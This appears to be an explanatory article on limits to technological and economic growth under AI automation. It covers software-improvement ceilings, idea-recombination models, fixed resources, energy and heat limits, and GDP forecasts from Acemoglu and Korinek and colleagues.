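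## Limits on how good technology can get

There is a limit to how much AI can improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips, because no program can do unlimited work on a given chip. People often call this saturation, but they use the word for three situations that affect growth very differently.

If ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more research than the last, but enough research always brings another. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in computer chips.

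Technology can also have a maximum level. Growth then ends near the maximum, however much research people or machines do.

Alternatively, only one component of technology may have a maximum. Once it reaches that maximum, any further growth has to come from the others. Candles can get only so bright, but lighting kept improving because people switched to electric bulbs.

*Technological progress vs diminishing returns*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, points out that progress can continue even when it is difficult, and considers whether it will eventually hit a "brick wall". The most plausible firm limit it identifies is diminishing returns combined with a shrinking population. In that case, as in the Empty Planet result, the world runs out of researchers while there are still ideas to find.

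### Adding a maximum to the equation

The idea production function sets no maximum on A, the level of technology. As long as somebody does research, the growth rate θR^λ A^(−β) stays above zero however high A gets, and A eventually doubles again, even if that takes thousands of years. Ord regards this as a by-product of the power-law form, in which returns diminish in the same way at every scale and so can never stop growth by themselves.

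A simple way to add a maximum is to multiply by one more factor:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β) (1 − A/A_max)

When technology is at 1% of its maximum, the new factor is 0.99 and barely slows growth. At half the maximum, the factor halves the growth rate. At the maximum, the factor is zero, so technology stops improving. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, limits both hardware and software in this way.

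Suppose r is above one and AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to A. Better technology then speeds up growth, while the new factor slows it. The growth rate rises until A/A_max equals (λ−β)/(1+λ−β), then falls.

For example, suppose software has room for ten doublings, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The ten doublings take about 39 months, and then progress stops. Without a maximum, the doublings would continue, and the level of software in the equations would reach infinity at 60 months.

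That calculation assumes that software improves at full speed until it hits the maximum. With the factor (1 − A/A_max), it slows down gradually:

| Months | Level of software (start = 1) | Share of the maximum | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 32 | 135 | 13% | 1.8 times |
| 40 | 512 | 50% | 1.3 times |
| 47 | 922 | 90% | 0.3 times |
| 55 | 1,014 | 99% | 0.03 times |

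Growth speeds up for the first seven doublings and slows down over the last three. For the first two years, the level of technology stays within about 3% of where it would be with no maximum, so someone watching the acceleration could not tell how far away the maximum was.

### How far AI software could improve

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much AI software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their estimate starts from the point when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast, and it assumes computing power stays fixed from then on.

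Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Training the first AI that can do all AI research might take 10^28, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person. Both figures are rough, so they use a range of 100 to a million times less efficient.

They then ask how much more efficient than a person a learner could be, and list possible gains:

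| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of the differences between people | 3–10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 |

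The first row comes from a rule that training a language model works best with about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has around 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. By that rule, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it learns from, though brains may not follow the rule.

Multiplying the factors gives a gain of about 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Combined with the gap between AI and human learning, these gains could make software 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient. Effective compute, which counts both better software and more computing power, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

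Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these are guesses. Even the low end, a million-fold improvement, is far outside experience. The training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. Davidson and Houlden reply that there is much more room to make AI more capable with the same computing power than to keep matching the same ability with less. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement.

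### How much progress would fit into a year

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. This slows progress much earlier than the factor (1 − A/A_max) does. In their central estimate, r starts at 1.2 with 11 years' worth of progress left before the limit, so it falls below one after a sixth of that progress. At that point, progress is only about 16% faster than at the start.

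Most of the speed in the central case therefore comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over the research and software progress becomes about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing values from their ranges. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and a roughly 20% chance that at least ten years would. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. These estimates measure progress in years at the recent rate, from software and computing power combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of combined progress require six years' worth of software progress.

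Fitting ten years of progress into one year requires distant limits and an r that stays high until software gets close to them. Davidson and Houlden think this combination is plausible but unlikely. The chance rises from 17% to 32% in a version where AI takes over research gradually, but that version also starts with a higher r and more distant limits.

How r falls is also a guess. Returns could worsen long before software nears its limits, perhaps because further gains need enormous experiments, or they could hold up until only a tenfold improvement remains.

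In Davidson and Houlden's equations, software doubles every two hours at its fastest when r and the distance are both at the top of their ranges and the jump is the central eightfold one. They also tried a version in which training new models has to speed up as progress does, and the results barely changed. But that version still allows training times to shrink indefinitely.

### Why growth may settle at a fast exponential

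If Ord is right that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, and ability also has a maximum, an explosion would go through several phases:

- At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI does more of the work, each round takes less time and the growth rate rises.
- Once rounds can't get any shorter, ability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
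- Near the maximum, each round adds less, and growth fades.

The fast exponential phase requires each round to add the same percentage. If a round takes at least a month and adds 10%, ability grows at most about threefold a year, no matter how capable the AI becomes. At that pace, a million-fold improvement, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, would take 12 years. If a round took a week, the same improvement would take less than three years.

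Ord finds it quite plausible that each round adds a constant percentage to ability, but gives no measurements to support this. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each round adds a smaller percentage, and growth slows even if ability has no maximum. If each round adds the same absolute amount, ability rises in a straight line and its growth rate falls.

Progress may also stop well below the highest possible intelligence. The best possible neural network might be much worse than some other kind of algorithm, or the training data might lack information about important subjects. A new approach or new data could then restart growth, since the apparent limit on technology would have been a limit on only one component.

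Whether technology appears to approach a maximum or to explode sometimes depends on how it is measured. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one task out of 100, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average time between mistakes can rise without limit, while the share of correct answers only approaches 100%. As Ord points out, the average time between mistakes could reach infinity at a finite date, which would just mean that the AI had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

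### Components with little room left

In AI engineering, a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Kernels are a natural target for AI to improve because engineers can easily measure how fast they run. But a chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a kernel that already uses 80% of that capacity can become at most 1.25 times as fast at the same calculations.

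Suppose kernels use half of a chip's capacity, AI raises this to 100% within a year, and all other software improvements make AI 2.5 times as efficient every year. Efficiency then rises fivefold in the first year and 2.5-fold in each later year. Perfecting the kernels has only a level effect, because it doubles efficiency once and leaves the later growth rate unchanged.

Many standard algorithms also have little room left to improve. *GATE* notes that a good share of standard algorithms already match a theoretical lower bound on how quickly the number of steps must grow with the size of the problem. Sorting a long list by comparing its items is one example. Programmers can still cut the time each step takes, or redesign the larger program so that it needs less sorting. Similarly, developers can design an AI model to need fewer multiplications or use less precise numbers, even if the kernels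 that do the multiplying are perfect.

Technology can keep improving only as long as some of its components can still improve. In *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), economies get better at a fixed set of capabilities by using them, and each capability has a ceiling. Growth ends once an economy reaches all the ceilings. New capabilities could keep growth going, but the basic model doesn't include any.

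### Whether ideas in general run out

Jason Crawford argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that innovation slows in some fields but people keep discovering new fields. Economists have tried to explain why this might continue by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a growth model in which new ideas come from combining existing ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, illustrates this with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, researchers gain 49 new ideas, and all 149 can then form further pairs. Growth is slow at first, but after a few more rounds the number of untried pairs explodes.

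Somebody still has to test each pair of ideas. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American output of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests a year. In the example, there are 1.6 million pairs to test in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth. From the sixth round on, growth depends on how much research society can pay for. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies in turning possible ideas into usable ones, because there is no shortage of possible ideas.

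In Weitzman's model, growth can stay steady, stop if combining ideas keeps getting harder, or explode if combining them keeps getting easier, for instance because of AI.

But these calculations count useful ideas without measuring how good they are. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) gives each combination, or recipe, a random productivity and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K, just as the chance that today is the hottest day on record falls as the record gets longer.

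If very good recipes are rare enough, each doubling of the number of recipes raises the best one by only a fixed amount. A number that doubles every year then gives productivity that rises in a straight line, so its growth rate falls towards zero. But each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, since every old recipe can be made with it or without it. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity can therefore grow exponentially too. The result depends on how rare very good recipes are:

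| Distribution of productivity among recipes | Long-run growth if ingredients grow by 2% a year |
|---|---|
| Lognormal (very good recipes are more common) | keeps rising |
| Exponential | 2% a year |
| Normal | 1% a year |
| Gompertz (very good recipes are extremely rare) | falls towards zero, though productivity keeps rising |
| Any distribution with a maximum | ends |

Jones's model still requires a growing number of researchers to add ingredients at a constant rate, so combining ideas doesn't remove the semi-endogenous limit on growth.

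Jones tests the model with patents. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum, in which very good ideas are more common, implies a constant number of new patents each year. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Counts of breakthrough patents and academic papers have also risen. Changes in patent law explain some of the increase in patents, but the overall pattern fits Jones's model better.

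None of this evidence can rule out a maximum recipe quality. The chance that the Kth recipe tried beats all the earlier ones is 1/K whatever the distribution of quality, so the number of patents depends on how fast people try recipes, not on how good recipes can get.

Another objection is that researchers could never examine so many combinations. Jones replies that people may reject most bad ones almost instantly, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. But according to the essay, progress must slow if sorting through combinations takes effort, because the effort society can spend grows more slowly than the number of combinations.

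AI could help sort through combinations of ideas, though probably not forever. The essay describes an argument by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that any AI would eventually face too many combinations to search. Just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. AI might find shortcuts that avoid most of the search, but if it still couldn't keep up with the growing number of combinations, progress would slow but not stop.

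The opposing view is that the world contains a finite stock of important discoveries. *Doomsayers are doomed to fail about the end of innovation*, in The Irish Times, cites David Lindley's 1994 book *The End of Physics* as an example and calls the idea "already discarded". But a huge number of possible combinations does not refute this view, because the best of them could still set a limit. There are far more possible chess games than anyone could play, yet no player can do better than perfect play. In Jones's terms, the disagreement is about whether the distribution has a maximum. If that maximum were far above today's technology, past growth would look much the same as if there were none.

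### What still grows after software stops improving

Once software reaches its maximum, the total work AI can do can still grow as fast as chip quality and the number of chips combined. By then, better software may have made the AI workforce very large. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to suggest that a million-fold rise in effective compute might turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Together, they would have as much thinking time as 3.6 billion people.

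AI systems could still do research on chips, medicine or materials even if they could no longer improve themselves. Davidson and colleagues model software and chips separately, and if software quality reaches a maximum, the software term drops out of their condition for explosive growth. If AI takes over the same share of work in every sector, the share needed for explosive growth then rises only from 13% to 15%. If chip quality reaches a maximum as well, it rises to 65%.

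If all technology reaches a maximum, long-run growth depends on whether production still needs people. Suppose it does, and technology can improve tenfold from today's level. With α at 0.4, once capital has caught up, income per person is about 46 times what it is now. At 2% growth a year, that would take almost two centuries. Income per person then stops rising, so the growth limit is zero.

If machines can do all the work, output can keep growing at the rate sA_max − δ, because people can build more machines. In the earlier example of fully automated production, output grew by 3% a year with today's technology. If technology reaches a maximum of ten times today's level, output grows by 75% a year. This growth requires no further discoveries, but every new machine needs materials, land and energy.

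## Limits from energy, land and materials

When machines do all the work, output can keep growing without new technology as long as people can keep building machines and increasing everything the machines need. People can't increase the area of the Earth or the sunlight that falls on it. Economists call such inputs fixed factors.

### How a fixed factor slows growth

Let T be the amount of the fixed factor and τ its share of income. If machines do all the work, then

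Y = A K^(1−τ) T^τ

This is Solow's production function with the fixed factor in place of labour, so capital has diminishing returns again. If τ is 0.1, doubling the number of machines raises output by 87%, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

But growth takes a long time to stop. Suppose, as before, that each unit of capital initially yields 0.4 units of output a year, people save 20% of income and 5% of capital wears out each year. Output then grows by 2.7% a year at first and levels off at about 69 times its starting level. If machines are cheaper, so that each unit of capital initially yields one unit of output a year, output levels off at about 260,000 times its starting level.

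If technology improves at a rate g_A and a fixed factor such as land earns a share τ of income, output grows at g_A/τ in the long run. That is 12% a year when g_A is 1.2% and τ is 0.1. If machines also do all the research, growth is explosive when r, the returns to research, is larger than τ. The same condition holds in Kremer's model of farming societies, where land limits the number of people rather than the number of machines. With r at 0.32, a fixed factor prevents an explosion if it earns a third of income, but not if it earns a tenth.

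Davidson and colleagues added a fixed factor with a 10% share to their model of software and chips. This raised the share of tasks that AI must take over for explosive growth only from 13% to 14%. If the 10% comes out of labour's share, the production term in their condition for explosive growth falls from 1 to 0.83. The much larger terms for software and chip research stay the same, so the threshold rises only from 13.3% to 13.6% before rounding. Without those larger terms, it would rise from 65% to 73%.

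### When nothing else can replace the fixed factor

These results assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one, so the fixed factor's share of income stays at a tenth however scarce it becomes. If σ is below one, that share rises as the other inputs become more plentiful.

The table starts with a fixed factor that earns 10% of income and shows what happens when all other inputs increase.

| σ | Output with 10 times as much of everything else | Output with unlimited amounts | Fixed factor's share of income after the tenfold increase |
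|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 times | unlimited | 10% |
| 0.75 | 7.2 times | 1,000 times | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 10 times | 53% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times | 96% |

At σ = 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold unless technology makes the fixed factor more productive. Better machines can't raise this limit, because the scarce input is now the fixed factor. With such a fixed factor, the model of Davidson and colleagues would have a limit on output even if AI took over every task.

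Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reasons that if a resource were becoming scarcer relative to labour, its price should rise relative to wages. In the United States, the prices of coal and petroleum instead fell relative to wages by a factor of five or more between 1880 and 1970. Copper, iron ore, lead and zinc became cheaper by 1.6 to 2.4% a year over about a century, and farmland by 0.8% a year after 1890. Timber was the main exception. Most of these declines stopped around 1970.

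This is good evidence that resources did not hold back an economy in which labour was scarce, but weaker evidence about one in which machines do the work. If wages rose by about 2% a year in purchasing power, minerals hardly became cheaper relative to other goods, and farmland became more expensive. Once people can build machines that substitute for workers, the supply of resources would have to keep up with the supply of those machines, which could grow much faster than the supply of labour ever did.

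### Living on a stock that runs out

Land remains after people use it, but oil is used up. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, predicted that depletion, pollution and population growth would probably end in a sudden collapse within a century. Two years later, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz published models of an economy that depends on a finite resource. Groth (2007), in *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-Renewable Resources*, summarises their shared question as whether consumption per person must eventually fall, given that resource use must.

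Stiglitz named three forces that could prevent this: technical change, replacing resources with capital, and increasing returns to scale. Solow showed how far capital alone could replace resources. Suppose technology and population are constant, capital never wears out, and capital and the resource earn shares α and γ of income. If people invest a constant amount each year, the capital stock K grows linearly. Output then stays constant if resource use falls in proportion to K^(−α/γ).

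With α at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, doubling the capital stock lets resource use fall to a sixteenth of its previous level. Use falls so quickly that the total over all time is finite, so a large enough resource stock lasts for ever. This holds whenever α is larger than γ. If α is smaller, total use is infinite and any resource stock eventually runs out.

The result is fragile, and Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) emphasise how badly a constant rate of depreciation undermines it. If 5% of capital wears out each year, a growing capital stock eventually needs more replacement than a constant output can provide. Capital then stops growing, resource use can't keep falling, and the resource runs out.

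The elasticity of substitution between capital and a resource such as oil, σ, matters even more. If σ is above one, an economy can produce without the resource. If σ is below one, each barrel of oil can support only a limited amount of output, however much capital people use with it. A finite stock of oil then supports a finite total of output over all time, so output must fall towards zero unless people find ways to use less oil per unit of output.

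Technology can do what capital can't. If σ is one and resource use falls by u percent a year, balanced growth in output per person is

[g_A − γ(n + u)]/(1−α)

where n is population growth. With g_A at 1.2%, n at 1% and u at 2%, income per person grows by 1.5% a year instead of 2%. People can make u as small as they like by starting with lower resource use, so growth is possible as long as g_A is larger than γn, which is only 0.1% a year here.

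Full automation makes this drag less important. If machines do all the work in this example, output grows at g_A/γ − u, or 10% a year.

However, all this takes g_A as given. Groth points out that it matters whether research needs the resource, directly or through the equipment it uses. AI researchers need electricity for all their work, whereas human researchers can do a good deal with little energy. If σ is below one in research, a fixed supply of power would limit research effort just as a fixed number of people does today, and technology would improve ever more slowly. Chips that do more work per unit of energy could raise that limit, but only while they keep improving.

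### How much resources slow growth

The main scenario of a 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth* had food production per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40% in three decades, which did not happen. In his response to the book, Nordhaus found that a few lines of algebra could reproduce the predicted decline, because the model left out continuing technological progress. With land and exhaustible resources each earning a tenth of income, progress of 0.25% a year was enough to reverse the decline, compared with historical rates of 1 to 2% in rich countries.

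Nordhaus estimated the drag on growth by comparing expected growth from 1980 to 2050 with growth in a world where resources remained available in unlimited amounts at 1980 prices. The estimates for environmental damage combine the damage itself with the cost of preventing it.

| Source | Growth lost, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
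| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Total | 0.31 |

This would reduce growth in output per person by about a fifth, from 1.6% to 1.29% a year. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative. They leave out problems such as tropical deforestation, and many later estimates of climate damage are higher.

The estimate doesn't carry over easily to explosive growth. At the 2.6% growth in total output that Nordhaus assumed, the economy expands sixfold in 70 years. At 30% it does so in seven years, and after that it is larger than anything the estimate covers. The drag also rises with growth, because Nordhaus calculated the loss from land by multiplying land's share of income by the growth rate. If that share stayed the same, the loss at 30% growth would still be small, at about 0.6 percentage points.

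### Factories and power first

The earliest limits would come from how fast people can build things such as chip factories. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would increase it ninefold in 682 days. Better chips and existing factories that switch to AI can provide some of this growth, but eventually it requires more factories.

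If each round of building took two years and doubled capacity, capacity would grow by 41% a year. Slow construction could therefore delay an acceleration without ruling out growth of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument about capital in general. China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, so 30% would be only twice the best precedent. But China was largely copying technology that already existed elsewhere, and could buy equipment from countries that already made it. A world expanding everywhere at once would have to make all its own equipment.

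Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is growth of about 15% a year. If data centres' demand doubled every year instead, it would equal the world's 2024 supply in about six years.

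Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places than they do globally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12% by 2028. The laboratory also found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Some companies avoid the grid queue by installing gas turbines next to their data centres, but they also have to wait for the turbines.

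These delays determine how quickly growth can speed up, which matters a great deal for forecasts of the next decade, but they don't set a permanent limit on growth. An economy can build more factories, power stations and grid connections, and AI might help build them faster.

### Minerals and land

Mineral reserves can grow even though nobody can make more copper, because they include only the deposits that are profitable to mine with present methods. *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth* (Stuermer and Schwerhoff, 2019) models companies that invest in better methods, which turn poorer deposits into new reserves. The model assumes that poorer ores are so much more plentiful that the total is effectively infinite. If so, the long-run limit comes from the energy and equipment needed to process more rock for each tonne of metal.

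In the short run, growth can be limited by how long it takes to open new mines. The International Energy Agency has estimated that it takes more than 16 years on average to get from discovering a deposit to producing from it. If demand for copper grew by 30% a year, it would rise about 70-fold in that time. Recycling can't fill the gap, because old equipment contains only a small fraction of the copper that a rapidly growing economy needs.

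Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 1.5 million of the world's 100 million habitable square kilometres are built up, so built-up land could expand about 67-fold. If it grew in proportion to output, it would cover all habitable land after about 210 years of 2% growth, or 16 years of 30% growth. Taller buildings would delay this, while keeping land for farms and nature reserves would mean reaching the limit sooner.

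Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that limits from energy, land and materials are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They estimate from history alone a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times as fast. This estimate is weak evidence because it rests on a single case. Growth has risen about 30-fold since the start of farming and met one such bottleneck, when population stopped responding to output. They think the true probability is substantially lower, because existing estimates of returns to scale are well above the 0.68 that their model needs for explosive growth. Even if a bottleneck pushed returns below that level, replacing human workers with digital ones could still make growth very fast for some time.

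### Energy and heat

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. The Sun delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing it at the top of the atmosphere, or about 174,000 terawatts for the whole planet. The Earth reflects about 30% of this to space and absorbs the other 120,000 terawatts or so, about 6,000 times what people use.

If energy use grows in proportion to output, growth of 2% a year would use up all of this energy in about 440 years, and growth of 30% would use it up in 33. Erdil and Besiroglu start from 40 terawatts of energy use and 44,000 terawatts of sunlight. Their figures leave room for only a 1,100-fold increase, but at 30% growth that shortens the time by six years. Because growth is exponential, even large errors in the inputs matter fairly little.

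Nuclear power doesn't depend on today's sunlight, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Producing 1,200 terawatts of heat would add 1% to the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That is about 2.4 watts per square metre, more than half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it might warm the planet by almost 2 °C. At 120,000 terawatts, the warming would be around 50 °C even without feedback from clouds or water vapour.

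| Limit, if use grows with output | Room for expansion | Time at 2% growth | Time at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All habitable land is built up | 67-fold | 210 years | 16 years |
| Waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60-fold | 210 years | 16 years |
| Energy use equals all absorbed sunlight | 6,000-fold | 440 years | 33 years |
| Energy use equals the Sun's total output | 19 trillion-fold | 1,540 years | 117 years |

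Solar power adds much less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But if solar farms produced an average of 20 watts per square metre, they would need a million square kilometres to supply today's energy. Supplying a hundred times as much would take an area as large as all the habitable land. Deserts and oceans could hold some of the panels. Beyond that, an economy on Earth would have to become more efficient or move its energy use into space.

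### When output grows faster than energy use

Energy use doesn't have to grow as fast as output. People can insulate houses, use more efficient engines, or spend more of their income on things that take little energy to make. If output grew by 2% a year while the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 1.5% a year, energy use would rise by less than 0.5% a year. It would then take about 1,850 years instead of 440 to reach the 120,000 terawatts.

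At 30% growth, the same improvement extends the time until energy use reaches that level only from 33 years to 35. If the energy per unit of output fell by 13% a year, it would take about 70 years. AI might speed up such improvements, but physical tasks such as lifting a load or melting steel each require a minimum amount of energy.

The same problem applies to materials. *The Role of Technological Change* (Ayres and Miller, 1980) describes how knowledge can replace scarce resources by making their use more efficient. But machines have to contain some material, and replacing worn-out parts takes a continuing supply, so efficiency has an upper limit. Recycling reduces the new material an economy needs, but it takes energy.

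### Can value grow without matter?

Even if the amount of energy and material were fixed, people might use it to make ever better things. For example, a better novel need not use more paper. Groth includes this among the ways to replace resources, since people can shift towards buying goods with less material content. It is unclear whether such improvements could continue for ever.

In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), Anders Sandberg and David Manheim argue that economic growth cannot continue forever unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, that volume would be growing by 0.3% a year, and after 10,000 years by 0.03%. An economy growing at any constant rate would eventually be growing faster than the space it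 could reach. After 100,000 years of 2% annual growth, output would be about 10^860 times today's, while our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms.

One objection to physical limits on growth is that value depends on how atoms are arranged, and there are vastly more possible arrangements than atoms. Sandberg and Manheim accept that value in this sense could rise far higher than output tied to physical resources. But they argue that it is still finite, because any being that values things is physical and can hold only a finite amount of information, so it can't distinguish infinitely many degrees of value.

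Critics can reply that statisticians measure economic growth by comparing each year with the one before and multiplying the changes together, not by measuring a total amount of value. They need to judge only that people would pay slightly more for this year's goods than for last year's, not that the final year's goods are 10^860 times as good as the first year's. This weakens the argument from absurdly large numbers but doesn't remove the limit. A finite set of possible goods can't keep improving for ever, so measured growth would stop once people had the best of them.

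The physicist Tom Murphy makes a different objection to permanent growth on a fixed energy supply. If the economy kept growing while energy use stayed constant, energy might become a vanishingly small part of spending. Eventually one person could afford to buy all of it, which makes no sense for something everyone needs.

A limited supply of energy can't become almost free, because people would bid up its price before anyone could buy it all. The economy could still grow. If energy and other physical goods remained a fifth of spending and their quantity never changed, improvements of 2.5% a year in everything else would give overall growth of 2%.

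That can continue only if people accept better software, films and conversation in place of more food, space and travel. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods is one, physical goods remain a fifth of spending. If it is 0.5, their share rises towards 100%, and unlimited improvement in everything else can raise output to at most five times its initial level.

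## Growth forecasts and the GDP record so far

A model with no limit on long-run growth can still predict ordinary growth for decades. On the simplest explosive path, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until income becomes infinite. With fifty years left, income grows at 2% a year, about the American average since 1870. Ten years later it grows at 2.5%. Nobody could detect that half-point rise, because annual growth often differs from its average by two percentage points, which makes a ten-year average uncertain by about 0.6 points.

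Growth can also stay far above its limit for years, as it did in the Solow model after saving doubled. A forecast for the 2030s therefore depends mostly on how quickly AI starts to affect output, and much less on the eventual growth rate. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation gives growth of 2.5% in 2075, while the fastest simulation of Davidson and colleagues reaches infinite output in six years.

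### From a discovery to GDP

A better AI model changes GDP only after businesses use it. Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms used it for few tasks, and only some of the time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which draws on these surveys, therefore assumes that in mid-2026 people used AI for only 10% of the work it could affect. Wider use takes investment in chips and power, and time to reorganise work around AI.

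Falling prices then reduce how much the new output adds to GDP growth. A product's contribution is roughly its share of spending times the growth in its quantity. If a product makes up 5% of spending and its quantity grows by 50% a year, it adds 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth. Suppose its price then falls tenfold relative to other goods. With an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, people buy about three times as much of it but spend about a third as much on it, so the same 50% growth adds 0.8 points.

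Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, predicted double-digit American growth because the number of tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process had risen 25-fold in a year. *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, objects that GDP measures value added, not activity. ARK also says the cost of running AI fell by more than 90%, and 25 times as many tokens at a tenth of the price is only 2.5 times the spending. ARK's other assumptions, productivity growth of 5–7% and labour growth of 1%, imply economic growth of only 6–8%.

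Meanwhile, spending shifts toward whatever has not become cheaper. The economist William Baumol described this in 1967. Sectors whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, so the slower sectors count for more in average productivity growth.

Earlier inventions such as electric light, antibiotics and computers transformed daily life, and some also made research more productive, yet Charles Jones finds no lasting change in American growth. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, suggests that it may have taken all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2%. This history is a good reason to doubt that one more invention will raise growth, but a weaker one if AI can also do the jobs that people moved into after earlier inventions.

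### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the best-known low forecast, estimates the ten-year gain in TFP by multiplying four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists them: AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, using it would be profitable for 23% of those, it would cut costs by 27%, and labour accounted for 53.5% of the value. The product is 0.66%, or less than 0.1% a year.

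Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8%. They put the affected tasks at 60% of GDP, the profitable share at 50% and the saving at 40%. Each input is 1.5 to 3 times Acemoglu's, and because the formula multiplies them, the result is ten times as large.

Acemoglu's figure was for the AI of its time, which mostly helped people write text and answer customers. By mid-2026, AI could affect about 14% of the economy's work, by Korinek and colleagues' cautious measure. Combined with their other starting values, that share implies that AI had already raised TFP by 0.25–0.4%, around half of the 0.66% Acemoglu expected over ten years. The calculation depends partly on an assumption about how much AI helps with each task, so it doesn't prove Acemoglu wrong. But 0.66% now looks more like a low estimate for 2030 than a central one for 2034.

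### Three scenarios for 2030

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI can take over or assist with cognitive work but does not directly affect other jobs. Cognitive work includes management, sales, office and professional jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. When AI displaces cognitive workers, they must look for other work, and unemployment rises if their search takes long.

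To first order, the gain in TFP is labour's share of income times three numbers: the share of work AI can affect, how often people use it there, and how much it helps. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The last number is a logarithm, equal to a productivity gain of 57%.)

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
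| How often people use AI for it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13.4% higher |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
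| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because automation makes capital more useful and people build more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than without AI. With capital's share of income at 0.4, this raises output by about 5%, more than the 3% that comes from higher productivity.

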